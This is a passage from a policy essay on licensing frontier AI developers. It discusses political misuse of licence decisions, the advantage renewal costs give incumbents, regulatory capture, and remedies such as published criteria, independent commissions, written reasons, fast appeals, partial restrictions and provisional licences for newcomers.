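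The public facts fit both a genuine security alarm and a grudge, and the secrecy makes it hard to tell which mattered more. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026), which disagrees with the Center for American Progress about much else, similarly complains that nobody knows what made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough.

Officials would have this kind of leverage even without licences. Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) points out that many frontier developers have government contracts, which officials could use to impose conditions without formal regulation. The organisation opposes mandatory approval and instead favours funding for government testing in partnership with the companies. A licensing law with public rules might still constrain officials more than private negotiations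 do.

### Incumbents and new entrants

Tying a licence's length to safety performance favours established developers, which can show inspectors years of repairs and drills. A new company can show only plans, and if the regulator gives it a short licence for that reason, it has to reapply more often and lenders may charge it more.

Suppose each application costs $10 million in staff time and outside advice. An established developer with a 24-month licence and yearly revenue of $10 billion would spend $5 million a year on applications, or 0.05 per cent of its revenue. A newcomer with a 12-month licence and yearly revenue of $100 million would spend $10 million a year, or 10 per cent.

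Guha, Lawrence and colleagues warn in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that some AI rules with a legitimate purpose could still help powerful incumbents and reduce competition. They expect demanding registration requirements to concentrate development in large organisations. This concern is stronger for licensing, which usually asks for more than registration does because officials review each applicant before granting permission. Guha and colleagues also question whether some proposals would reduce the harm that motivates them. For example, controlling laboratory materials might do more to prevent biological weapons than controlling language models.

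Carpenter and Ezell argue that a regulator might prefer a few large companies, because large companies have compliance departments that produce records and answer questions, and because officials can watch five companies more easily than 500. They suggest that approval systems like the one for drugs may depend partly on the industry having few firms, though they say nobody has proved this.

When there are only a few developers, inspectors can watch each one closely, but the regulator will find it harder to refuse renewal because the country can less easily do without any of them. If the cost of renewals drives small companies out, refusing the rest will be harder still.

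A small group of companies can also capture a regulator, so that it serves their interests instead of the public's. An AI regulator would depend on the companies for much of its information, and its staff might hope to work for them later. A government may need a lot of independent expertise, as in banking, where US agencies employed more than 60,000 examiners in 2022, according to Carpenter and Ezell.

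A law could exempt small companies, but the exemption may not last. In his proposal for private governance, Ball warns that a fixed threshold for frontier models will eventually cover smaller firms as the technology becomes cheaper. A regulator could raise the threshold every year, although the largest developers would have a reason to oppose this.

### Which remedies would help?

Published criteria would make it harder for officials to punish a company for its politics and would help a licensing law survive a free-speech challenge. But detailed criteria go out of date, and they can strengthen a company's claim that it is entitled to renewal. Schuett and colleagues would start with broad principles, partly because they assume that frontier developers can cope with uncertainty about the rules. Google may be able to, but a newcomer seeking its first loan could find the uncertainty much harder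 to bear. Specific rules would also leave a biased official less room to invent a reason for refusal.

An independent commission, whose members come from both parties and serve terms ending in different years, would make it harder for a president to dictate a decision. The FCC had this structure when the Washington Post's licences came up for renewal. It reached a fair result but could not prevent the cost and delay. The protection also depends on how freely a president can dismiss commissioners, and the Supreme Court has widened that power in recent years. A commission does little to prevent regulatory capture, since companies can lobby several commissioners just as they can lobby a single regulator.

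If the regulator had to give written reasons, a court could compare how it treated different companies. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), a village demanded a 33-foot strip of land from a homeowner to connect her to the water supply, but only 15 feet from others. The Supreme Court allowed her to sue even though she did not belong to a group the law specially protects. A developer that received a shorter licence than a rival with the same record could make a similar claim, but it would have to show the difference had no rational basis. Mark and Scher advise regulators to document each company's failures for this reason. If the reasons included secret information, a judge could read the full version while the public saw a summary.

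Fast appeals would help both a wronged company and a regulator with a good case. The two court cases over Uber's London licence took about nine and ten months. The rules must also state what happens if someone misses a deadline. *Certified Safe* describes how a 1938 law gave the US drug regulator only 60 days to reject an unsafe drug, a limit Congress raised to 180 days in 1962. If an AI regulator missed its deadline, automatic renewal would reward companies for causing delay, while automatic refusal would let officials close a company by doing nothing. A better default would be to hold larger training runs until the regulator decided.

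Partial restrictions would make the threat of punishment more believable, because a regulator could stop a new training run without disconnecting hospitals and banks. But the company must be able to carry out the restrictions, unlike the June ban on foreign users, which led Anthropic to switch off two models for everyone. Restrictions that cause the public little disruption are also easier for officials to misuse. The Center for American Progress proposes allowing temporary restrictions on a model, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a vote in Congress to overturn them.

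The regulator would also have to enforce any conditions it imposed. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the US regulator approved in 2008. Companies had promised 85 further studies as part of the approvals, but had completed only 26 five years later. A renewal date would give an AI regulator a set time to ask for unfinished work, provided it was willing to shorten the next licence if the company still hadn't done it.

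Provisional licences would let newcomers start before they had a safety record. A new developer could accept a limit on computing power in exchange for a simpler application and a lower fee, then earn a full licence by passing inspections. The limit would have to apply to everyone who controls the company, or a large developer could avoid it by setting up several small ones. It would also have to be high enough for the newcomer to build a competitive product, but at that level the newcomer's models might be as dangerous as anyone else's.
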